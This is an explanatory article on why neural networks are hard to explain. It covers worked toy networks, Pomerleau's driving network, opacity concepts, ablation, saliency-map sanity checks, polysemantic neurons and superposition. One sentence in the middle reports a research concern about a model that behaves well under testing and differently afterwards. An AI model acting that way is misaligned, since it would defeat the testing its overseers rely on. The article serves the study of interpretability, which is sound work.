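# The black box problem in deep learning, and whether neural networks can be explained in parts that people can understand

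## What the term black box means for a neural network

In deep learning, the black box problem is the difficulty of explaining how a neural network gets from its input to its output. A neural network is a program made of many small arithmetical units. Deep learning involves stacking these units in layers and having a computer set the numbers inside them from examples. Engineers have long used "black box" for a device they know only by its inputs and outputs. The term fits neural networks imperfectly, because anyone who has a network's file can print every number in it, but nobody can explain how those numbers produce most of what a large network does.

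### A network small enough to work by hand

A simple network might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, two hidden neurons and one output. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In this example, the function replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves any other sum unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons that process the same incoming numbers in parallel form a layer, and "hidden" means only that the layer is between the input and the output.

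Let the first hidden neuron have weights 1 and 1 and a bias of 0, and let the second have weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. The output is 1 times the first activation plus −2 times the second. Now feed in 1 and 1. The first neuron computes 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, the second computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The other inputs work the same way:

| Inputs | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output |
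|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 (the sum was −1) | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, and this network has nine of them, counting a bias of 0 at the output. A person can explain what they do. The first neuron counts the inputs that are on, the second responds only when both are on, and the output is the count, minus 2 when both are on. Without the nonlinear function, the whole network would collapse into a single sum, 2 minus the number of inputs that are on, and no choice of weights would produce the right output for every input.

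A person chose the weights in this example, but in practice they are set by training. Suppose the weight from the second neuron to the output starts at −1 instead of −2. For the inputs 1 and 1, the output is then 2 − 1 = 1, when it should be 0. Training measures the error, often as the square of the difference, and calculates how fast the error would grow if the weight rose slightly. For this weight the rate is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 (twice the difference, times the activation of the second neuron). Training then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. If the step is a tenth of the rate, the weight goes from −1 to −1.2 and the output falls to 0.8. Each repetition removes a fifth of the remaining difference, so after twenty steps the output is about 0.01. Real training adjusts all the weights together over many examples, but it uses the same step, and nothing in the procedure specifies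 what any neuron should stand for.

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, does this arithmetic on a far larger scale. It turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through dozens of layers. Some layers consist of neurons much like the two above, while others, called attention layers, update the numbers at one position in the text using the numbers at earlier positions. The network then assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one of the high-scoring tokens as the next token, and the computation runs again with that token added. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who had led the interpretability team at OpenAI, said the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters.

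### A program that nobody wrote

Neural networks are hard to understand partly because of their size, and partly because nobody writes the computations they learn. Developers choose the layers, the examples and the measure of error, and training determines the rest of the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." When ordinary software behaves strangely, somebody can ask the programmer or read the source code, where variables have names and functions have purposes. A trained network has no programmer who could explain it in this way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah compared it to a binary found on the internet that does things no one knows how to program. A binary is a compiled program, a file of machine instructions without the readable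 source. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because a binary was compiled from source code that someone wrote with a purpose, and a trained network never had such a source.

Dean Pomerleau ran into the black box problem in 1991, when he was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University teaching a neural network to drive. The network drove well until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel, as he recalled in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016). The network was tiny by present standards. It took in a picture of 30 by 32 pixels and passed the 960 values to four hidden neurons, which fed 30 outputs, each standing for a steering direction. Waibel counts 3,994 weights in *ALVINN*, a lecture named after the driving system. The network learned by watching a person drive for about four minutes.

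Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes what such a network learned on a multi-lane highway. The left edge of the picture showed only grass throughout the training stretch, which was under two miles long. The grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner, which grew larger the further left the vehicle was and the more it needed to turn right. The triangle's size therefore predicted the correct steering direction very well, and the network came to depend on it. A diagram of the weights showed large values at the upper corners of the picture, while the centre and bottom, where most of the road was, had little influence. The steering error more than doubled on test pictures where a guardrail replaced the grass. Pomerleau wrote that the network would have driven off the road there if it had been steering by itself.

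He tried a standard remedy, adding random noise to the training pictures so that the network would not rely on accidental features of the data, but the driving got worse. The noise obscured the thin lane markers, which were the more reliable guide, and left the big patch of grass visible. The result baffled him until he looked at what the noisy pictures still contained. Rereading his own code would not have helped, because the rule about grass was not in it.

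### Four complaints under one name

People who call an AI system a black box may mean different things. In her 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. In the first, a company keeps its model secret, and disclosure would solve the problem. In the second, the code may be public, but the reader lacks the training to understand it and would need to learn programming. The third would remain even if the code were public and the reader could program. It comes from a mismatch between the way machine learning handles very many quantities at once and what Burrell called human-scale reasoning, which a person can carry out and check.

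A fourth complaint is that a network's output is unpredictable, which is easy to confuse with a lack of explanation. A chatbot usually picks its next token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A die roll is also unpredictable, but people understand how dice work. Behaviour can also be predictable without being explained. Pomerleau's network kept the van an average of 6.9 centimetres from the centre line over a 140-metre test road, compared with 5.7 for the human who had trained it. A passenger who had watched a few runs could have predicted the next one without knowing how the network did it.

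The black box problem proper is the case where an expert has every weight and can compute every activation but still has no explanation. Philosophers of science had a term for something close to this before deep learning became widespread. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter for knowing and justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run too fast and involve too much for any person or group to follow.

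How much this settles depends on what counts as "relevant". If every multiplication counts, then every large computation is essentially opaque and neural networks are not special, since a trillion multiplications, at one a second, would take a person more than thirty thousand years. But in the small network above, a person who has the sentence about counting the inputs doesn't need to keep all nine parameters in mind. For Humphreys, which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process. His earlier book *Extending Ourselves*, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, allowed for two sources of opacity: a process too fast to follow and the absence of any explicit algorithm that links inputs to outputs. A neural network does not fit the second source neatly. Its arithmetic is explicit, but it lacks an algorithm in the everyday sense of a series of steps that each have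 a purpose.

Claus Beisbart proposes a different definition, in which a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems more useful here because it allows for partial success and focuses on the reasons behind an outcome rather than a full list of steps. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues against the whole tradition that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the observer's limits. If he is right, a smarter or more patient observer would not necessarily understand more. We need evidence from real networks to judge how far that worry applies, since a network may also have a simple description that nobody has found yet.

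Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water. The result would be "a mountain of computer tape", and no one would know where in it to look for turbulence or temperature. Physicists already had the concept of temperature, but researchers still have to find the concepts for most of what happens inside a language model. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, therefore prefers the term glass box. "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he says in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, an interview. That term fits for researchers who have the weights, but customers of a company that keeps them private also can't see inside the model.

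### Watching a neuron and changing it

Even when every part of a network is visible, recording which inputs activate each neuron can give a misleading picture of what the neurons do. Suppose the small network gains a third hidden neuron with the same incoming weights and bias as the second, but with a weight of 0 to the output. The second and third neurons then have identical activations on every input. Both are active exactly when both inputs are on, so an observer might conclude that both help produce the answer 0 in that case. But when both inputs are 1, forcing the second neuron to 0 changes the output from 0 to 2, while forcing the third to 0 leaves the output unchanged.

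An intervention deliberately changes an internal value to observe the effect on the output. Ablation, the kind used here, removes a part altogether. An intervention tests whether a behaviour depends on a neuron, while correlation shows only that the neuron's activity goes along with the behaviour. The second neuron's value is zero on three of its four inputs, but in a large network a neuron may never have that value in normal running. Setting it to zero may then cause damage that reveals little about the neuron's usual function.

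One of the four hidden neurons in the network Pomerleau used to steer a vehicle was active for a wide range of road positions, so he could learn almost nothing from when it was active. It looked like a defect because it pushed *against* the correct steering direction for nearly all of those positions. He then multiplied its activation by its weights to the outputs for each road position, and found that it was suppressing wrong steering directions, which kept the vehicle from steering that way. In a network with one hidden layer, that product is exactly what an output's sum would lose if someone removed the neuron. In a network with many layers, the effect spreads through all the later neurons, so researchers have to change the neuron's value and run the rest of the network again to measure it.

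Likewise, a network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019 researchers trained many "probes", small classifiers that try to read some property, such as the length of a sentence, from a network's activations. The probes found many such properties. But a probe would also read "both inputs on" from the idle third neuron in the example, which the network doesn't use.

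Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a network's internal parts cause its behaviour. As early as 1986, Geoffrey Hinton showed that neurons in a small network could learn to encode recognisable features of concepts. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what an image network had learned, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns deeper in. In 2020 Olah and others published the "Circuits" work, which treated a network as a set of meaningful features joined by understandable algorithms, and separate groups of researchers gradually came together under the name mechanistic interpretability. They aim for an explanation with few enough parts for a person to follow, which can be difficult because many single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

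People want such explanations for different reasons. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi imagines a network trained on old mammograms that flags a healthy woman's tissue as likely to turn cancerous. She would have to decide about surgery without knowing what the risk factor was. Banks in many countries must by law explain why they refused a loan. Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at CERN, wants to know how two classes of things differ, and is not content with a machine that can tell them apart. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, thinks people worry too much about this, since they trust their own brains without knowing how those work. But people are familiar with the ways human drivers fail, and few would have guessed that a neural network driving a car could lose the road because a patch of grass had disappeared. Pomerleau argued similarly in his thesis that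 understanding how a system works can show where it is likely to fail before it does, which matters most where mistakes can be catastrophic. For Barez and colleagues, the pressing concern is a model that behaves well under testing and differently afterwards. Tests of behaviour may miss this, and they hope that examining the model's internal computation would reveal it, though they grant that it is unclear whether present methods can do so.

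## What an explanation must be like for a person to follow it

Whether researchers have explained part of a network depends on what counts as an explanation. One demanding answer is that an explanation must be human-scale, with few enough parts for a person to follow and check it, and a meaning for each part that someone can state. The argument for this standard starts from the claim that a complete list of weights and activations is accurate but explains nothing. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, so an explanation needs parts that a person can take a few at a time and whose effects they can work out separately. If there are very many such parts, they must also be organised. Each step in this argument is open to objection, and some of the objections are partly right.

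### A complete record of a network

A person reading one weight per second would take about 31,700 years to read a trillion weights, and would still have to read the activations, which change with every input.

Even a short, complete description of a network can be hard to understand, so length isn't the main problem. The network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on has nine parameters: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2, 0. Anyone can read the list in seconds, but they still have to work out what the two hidden neurons do.

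In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, the Google Brain researcher Been Kim says that people don't think in the values at a neural network's nodes. They describe a photograph by mentioning a dog with puffy hair, not by listing the colours of pixels 100 to 200. She disagrees with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who she recalls calling neural networks "superinterpretable" already because anyone can look up the value at every node. Her method starts from a human concept. For example, a doctor collects about 20 images of fused glands, which can indicate cancer, and the method tests how strongly that concept raises the network's prediction of cancer.

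Even if Kim is right, ordinary data analysis might still find the explanation in the record. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that idea on a device engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which made it possible to simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation generated about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, and they analysed the data as neuroscientists would analyse recordings from a brain.

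| Method | Result on the chip | Shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games | The result does not reveal what any transistor does |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting it |
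| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs were almost uncorrelated | Larger groups were strongly coordinated |
| Averaging the activity of whole regions | Rhythms resembling those of a brain | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences between regions | The method missed others, such as the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
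| Reducing all the activity to six underlying signals | Some signals matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip carries out an instruction remained unexplained |

The removals matter most here, because researchers also test neural networks by removing parts, a method called ablation. Of the chip's transistors, 385 were necessary for some games but not others. These transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip contains a Donkey Kong transistor. Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a part, but researchers then have to work out what the part does.

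Computer science students learn a much better explanation of how a processor works. The processor reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the processor, it sends those numbers to an adder and saves the result. The adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Most of this explanation doesn't refer to individual transistors.

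Jonas and Kording concede that brains differ from processors, and that removing transistors might have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a game. A better method might still work, but the study gives reason to doubt that a complete record and standard analysis are enough to explain a system, since here they missed an explanation that was already in the textbooks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, see the same problem in neural networks. They compare researchers to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body and still has to explain how the body works.

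### How much a person can follow at once

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation needed for a prediction. A reasonable time is subjective, but he thinks human cognition is limited enough to keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. On this definition, a model's size matters more than its type. A deep decision tree, which is a large chart of yes-or-no questions, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, even though people often describe decision trees as interpretable and neural networks as opaque.

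The size of an explanation can mean the size of the whole model or of the part that applies to one case. If every case in a decision tree passes through ten yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to a different next question, the whole tree has 1,023 questions. A person can easily follow one case through such a tree without being able to take in the whole tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees so that people can simulate them.

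Experiments support the idea that smaller models are easier to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run models on given inputs, and found that people were less accurate when the models had more operations. But models with more operations may differ in other ways. To address this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, in which they showed people the same predictions and changed only how they presented the model.

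In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a simple model. It multiplied each property of an apartment by a fixed amount, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and added up the results. Some participants saw a version with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw a version with eight. Half of the people with each version could see the multipliers. A fifth group had no model. After ten practice apartments, the participants with a model had to guess what it would predict for new ones.

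Showing people more of a model can make them worse at predicting its output. People who saw the two-input model with its multipliers guessed best, by about twelve standard errors. Those who saw all eight multipliers of the eight-input model guessed worst, worse even than people who saw none. Both results recurred among 750 new participants after the researchers cut the prices to a tenth. The researchers had not registered the comparison involving the eight-input model in advance, but its recurrence makes a fluke unlikely.

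People followed the small visible model's advice no more closely than that of the hidden eight-input model, although following it would have improved their estimates. Predicting a model and catching its errors also seem to be separate skills. When the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high, people who could see the multipliers were less likely to correct the mistake. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual layout almost removed this difference, so the researchers suspect that the visible details had distracted people from the apartment itself.

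These participants were laypeople, each paid $2.50 in the first two experiments, and a specialist with software and months to work can follow more. Mathematicians check proofs that nobody could hold in mind whole, because they can check one step at a time and write down what they have established. A person therefore doesn't need to take in an entire model at once, but each step must be small enough to follow, and the person must be able to rely on earlier steps without rechecking them.

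### Parts with separate meanings and effects

To follow an explanation step by step, a person needs parts that make sense by themselves. Lipton calls a model *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one question in a medical decision tree might be whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. He warns that such explanations can be fragile. The meaning of a weight can depend on the rest of the model. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If frail people are more likely to get vaccinated, the weight may be positive in a model without those inputs, because vaccination is correlated with frailty.

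A short description can still be hard to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a file into a zip archive makes it smaller but no easier to understand.

Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* gives a fuller argument for separate parts. It develops his comparison between a network and a compiled program. A line such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. To find out, a reverse engineer has to divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each one represents. A neural network's activations correspond to this memory. The number of possible combinations of activations grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody can study the combinations one by one. Olah concludes that researchers must break the activations into pieces they can understand independently.

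Twenty units that can each be on or off have 2^20, or 1,048,576, joint states, and 30 units have more than a billion. But if each unit has the same effect on the output regardless of the others, 20 descriptions are enough for the 20 units, and anyone can find the effect of a joint state by adding up the effects of the units that are on.

The number of things to examine grows if the units' effects depend on one another. If pairs of units can have effects of their own, a person has to examine 190 pairs as well as the 20 units. Groups of three add another 1,140. If any combination might matter, the total is back to 1,048,576.

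This already happens with the two inputs of the nine-parameter network. Turning on the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 when the second is off, but lowers it from 1 to 0 when the second is on, so nobody can say what the first input does without mentioning the second. The hidden neurons are better parts because each one's effect on the output doesn't depend on the other. Each unit of activation in the first neuron adds 1 to the output, and each unit in the second subtracts 2. Their activations are still related, since the second neuron is active only when the first has an activation of 2.

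Checking parts in pairs can also give a false impression of independence. Suppose two coin tosses set the inputs of this network. Either input alone gives an observer no information about the output, but the two together determine it. Jonas and Kording found a similar problem on their chip. Pairs of transistors were so weakly correlated that treating them all as independent seemed reasonable, but that assumption failed badly at predicting the joint activity of 64 transistors.

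Olah once favoured trying to understand only the joint states that occur, on the grounds that most of the million never do. He gave up this approach because realistic inputs still vary in too many ways. For example, almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. He allows exceptions for very small networks, which may have few enough inputs to study directly, and for some networks made only of attention layers, which researchers can describe in terms of their inputs and outputs without interpreting the activations in between.

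A deeper objection is that a network's natural parts may have no meaning for people. Olah dislikes defining a feature as a property that someone can put into words, because a network might use properties that humans don't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the opposite assumption explicit in their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise (apply what they learned to new cases). They regard mechanistic interpretability as hopeless without this assumption. If the conjecture is false, some networks won't have the meaningful parts that people need to follow an explanation.

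### Organising a very large number of parts

Language models have millions of neurons and probably represent even more features. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that researchers can understand all these features the way people understand a large database. A database may have far too many entries for anyone to read, but people can understand it because the entries follow a structure. Engineers already understand microprocessors this way, since they can think about an adder without tracking its transistors.

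Olah's main evidence is that features often come in families. Image networks contain sets of neurons that detect the same pattern at different angles or sizes, and the connections between them vary in the same regular way. Some language models appear to have neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. If such a family covered 1,000 tokens in each of 20 languages, one sentence with blanks for the token and the language could replace 20,000 descriptions.

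A database is organized because somebody designed it that way, and a network may be less orderly. In image networks built with parallel branches, similar neurons tend to gather in the same branch, but this pattern breaks down in the later layers. Olah, who calls his whole essay speculative, suspects the cause is superposition, a hypothesized way for networks to store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

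A second difficulty is that, even if the structure exists, understanding it doesn't reveal every detail. Someone who knows how a bank arranges its accounts still doesn't know which ones are overdrawn. Similarly, a person looking for one dangerous behaviour in a language model may care about a single unusual detail rather than the general pattern. Organisation makes that detail easier to find if the person knows what to look for.

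### Explanations that are easy to follow but false

An explanation can have a few meaningful, separate parts and still describe the wrong computation. Suppose a second network has the same layout as the nine-parameter one, with all biases set to 0. Its first hidden neuron has weights 1 and −1, its second has weights −1 and 1, and the output adds the two activations. The first neuron is active when only the first input is on, and the second neuron is active when only the second input is on. The output is therefore 1 when exactly one input is on, as in the first network.

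A person who used this second network to explain the first would predict all four outputs correctly but be wrong about how the first network produces them. An intervention or an unusual input can reveal the mistake. With both inputs on, setting the original network's second neuron to 0 changes the output from 0 to 2, while the explanation predicts no change. Given inputs of 2 and 0, the original network outputs 0, but the explanation predicts 2.

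Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that the explanation has *behavioural* faithfulness, because it gives the same outputs as the network on the four inputs, but lacks *explanatory* faithfulness, because its intermediate steps differ from the network's. The distinction matters because an explanation that matches only the network's outputs on familiar inputs can fail on new ones, where people most need it.

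Saliency maps are an example of persuasive explanations that turned out to be poor guides to the network. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image network's decision. The simplest type uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided BackProp makes the same calculation but replaces negative values with zero as it works back through the neurons. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noted in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that visual appeal had often guided the design of these methods.

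"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested the maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting at the output. A map that depends on those weights should change substantially. The gradient maps did, as did those from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. But the maps from Guided BackProp and from its combination with GradCAM stayed almost the same on every network and data set tested. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a trained network.

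In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten 0, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The shape of the digit also remained visible with methods that multiply the gradient by the input, because the background pixels had a value of 0 and the product was therefore 0 there whatever the network had learned. Numerical comparison showed that the signs of the values had changed, which a person glancing at the picture could easily miss.

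Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Randomising the weights would also change a meaningless pattern calculated from them. Researchers still use the test to rule methods out, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image network. Kim says in the Quanta interview that such checks also matter because psychologists have repeatedly found it easy to get people to trust something. A clear picture of a bird's outline may convince viewers because they recognise the bird.

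### Explaining the training instead

Some researchers think that looking for meaningful parts inside a network is the wrong approach. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes an alternative in which understanding a network means knowing its architecture, training objective and learning algorithm, from which its particular computations emerge. This kind of explanation is appealing because it is short. A programmer needs fewer than a hundred lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights.

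The training data are much less compact, however. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* points out that an explanation of this kind might have to include all of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures. The review also mentions evidence that researchers could predict up to 95% of a network's weights from the other 5%. That suggests the weights have a good deal of regularity, but shortening the list of weights would not by itself make it understandable.

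Explaining a network by how it was trained can be useful. Pomerleau could explain from the training pictures why his driving network relied on grass, but he needed the diagram of the weights to see how heavily it did. The pictures also contained lane markings, and he could not tell in advance from the training rule whether the grass or the markings would matter more.

The two small networks show this limitation more clearly. They have the same architecture, and both give the right output for all four training examples. Training that starts at either set of weights leaves them unchanged, because the error is already zero. The same recipe can therefore produce either network, even though the two work differently and disagree on the inputs 2 and 0. Adding the starting weights to the recipe would determine which network results, but a person would have to carry out the training to find out. They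 would then have a complete list of weights and would still need to understand how the network works.

A network's history can explain why it acquired a behaviour, but people also need an explanation of what the network now computes. The argument so far gives four tests for that explanation.

| Test | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Few parts | A person can follow each step while thinking about only a few parts | A tree of 1,023 questions presented all at once |
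| Stated meanings | Someone can say what each part represents or does | A compressed file of weights |
| Separate effects | A person can work out what a part does without considering every combination of the others | The two inputs of the nine-parameter network |
| Faithfulness | The steps match those of the network, and changing a part has the predicted effect | A saliency map that barely changes when the weights become random |

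Improving an explanation on one of these requirements may make it worse on another. For example, leaving out parts with small effects makes an explanation easier to follow but less faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right balance depends on the purpose. A rough explanation may be enough for somebody who wants to steer a model's behaviour, but not for somebody who wants a guarantee about what the model will do, because the omitted parts might matter in a case the guarantee has to cover.

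## Single neurons as the parts to be explained

Neurons are the obvious parts to try first. They already exist in the network, so nobody has to train a second model to find them, and a researcher can read a neuron's activation on any input or set it to zero and see what changes. If each neuron had a single meaning that someone could state, neurons could serve as the parts of an explanation, though the explanation of a large network would be long.

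Some early results encouraged this hope. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected neurons by hand in networks that read text one piece at a time. They found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or the length of a line, although nobody had specifically trained the networks to represent any of these. But training doesn't require a neuron to have just one meaning. As early as 1986, Hinton and others had discussed how a network can instead represent a concept by a pattern of activity across many neurons, each of which also helps to represent other concepts.

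### What researchers found in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an image network that Google published in 2014, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It became the network that interpretability researchers studied most closely. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues described neurons in it that had clear meanings, including some that responded to curves at a particular angle. To check this, they looked at the photographs that activated such a neuron most, generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, tested it on drawn curves at many angles, and read the weights from earlier neurons.

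One neuron that detected cars had positive weights from a window-detecting neuron in the upper part of its field of view and from a wheel-detecting neuron in the lower part. A person can follow this explanation and check it, for instance by turning a picture of a car upside down and seeing whether the neuron responds less.

Neuron 4e:55 (unit 55 in layer 4e) was harder to explain. It responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and his co-authors concluded that these had no subtle property in common, because the artificial images that activated the neuron showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called such a neuron polysemantic, which means that it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

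Polysemantic neurons make the weights ambiguous. If a later neuron has a large positive weight from 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, the weight doesn't show whether the later neuron detects cats or cars. The ambiguity multiplies with each additional polysemantic neuron. Ten neurons with three meanings each allow 3^10, or 59,049, combinations of one meaning per neuron, and a person who wants to know what the ten contribute to a later neuron has to work out which combinations matter.

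The car neuron raised another problem, because in the next layer the car feature seemed to spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers suggested that the network was saving space by storing the feature in neurons it already used to detect something else, and they called this superposition.

### Clear patterns that turned out to be misleading

Even a neuron that seems to have one meaning may not. The usual way to interpret a neuron in a language model is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for the same neurons in BERT, a Google language model, using several collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, books and questions from the website Quora. A neuron's top sentences from one collection often suggested a single clear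 pattern, but the pattern was different in another collection.

For example, a neuron's activation might rise by 1 when a sentence contains a date and by another 1 when it is a question. An encyclopedia has many dates and few questions, so the sentences that activate the neuron most would all contain dates, and it would look like a date detector. On a website for questions, it would look like a question detector, and each description would fit all the examples it was based on.

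Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to this narrowness of text collections and partly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The researchers found the same illusion in weighted combinations of neurons. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has one meaning.

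A better test is whether people can use what they have learned about a neuron to predict its response to new images. Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel ran such a test in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). For each unit, a participant saw a set of images that activated it strongly and a set that activated it weakly. The participant then saw two new images and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. The experiment covered 767 units in nine image networks and collected more than 120,000 answers.

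The researchers tested whether larger and more accurate networks had units that were easier to understand, and found no such effect for the size of the network or the amount of training data. None of the newer networks had more understandable units than InceptionV1, which was then almost a decade old, and some had less understandable ones. Participants did better with photographs as examples than with artificial images made to activate the unit.

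The experiment tests whether people can predict a unit's responses, not whether the unit has a single meaning. If the examples for 4e:55 included both cats and cars, a participant could learn to pick either one without seeing any connection between them. The participants also saw only a handful of images and couldn't examine the weights, so a specialist might have found meanings they missed.

Single neurons seemed even harder to explain in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, which are the messages a browser sends to a website. In the same year, OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to write short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in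 a neuron's activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

### How a network could store more features than it has neurons

The leading explanation for these results was superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. A network may benefit from representing far more features than it has neurons. The hypothesis is that it does this by representing features as overlapping directions in the space of activations.

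Anthropic researchers made this idea precise in 2022 with a toy model, a network small enough to study completely. It squeezes a list of feature values into a smaller number of hidden units and then tries to recover the original list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, and W is a grid of weights in which each column gives one feature's direction. Multiplying x by W produces the hidden activations. Multiplying those by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far the hidden activations point along each feature's direction. The bias b shifts each result up or down, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero, like the nonlinear function in the nine-parameter network.

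Suppose there are five features and only two hidden units. Two units define a plane, and five arrows of length 1 fit evenly into a plane if neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. The result for a feature that is absent depends on the angle between its arrow and the arrow of the active feature. It is the cosine of that angle, which is 0.31 at 72 degrees and −0.81 at 144 degrees. Leaving out the bias for now, the network gives these outputs, with the value before ReLU in brackets where it was negative:

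| Feature (angle) | Only A active | A and B active | A and C active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0°) | 1 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| B (72°) | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| C (144°) | 0 (−0.81) | 0 (−0.50) | 0.19 |
| D (216°) | 0 (−0.81) | 0 (−1.62) | 0 (−0.50) |
| E (288°) | 0.31 | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.50) |

When only A is active, the network recovers it, but its neighbours B and E wrongly read 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes both errors but also lowers the reading for A from 1 to 0.69. Making all the arrows about 20% longer and the bias slightly more negative corrects this. Five features then fit into two hidden units without error, provided that only one is active at a time and its value is 1.

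Two active neighbours cause no trouble either. With the bias of −0.31, A and B both read 1 and everything else reads 0.

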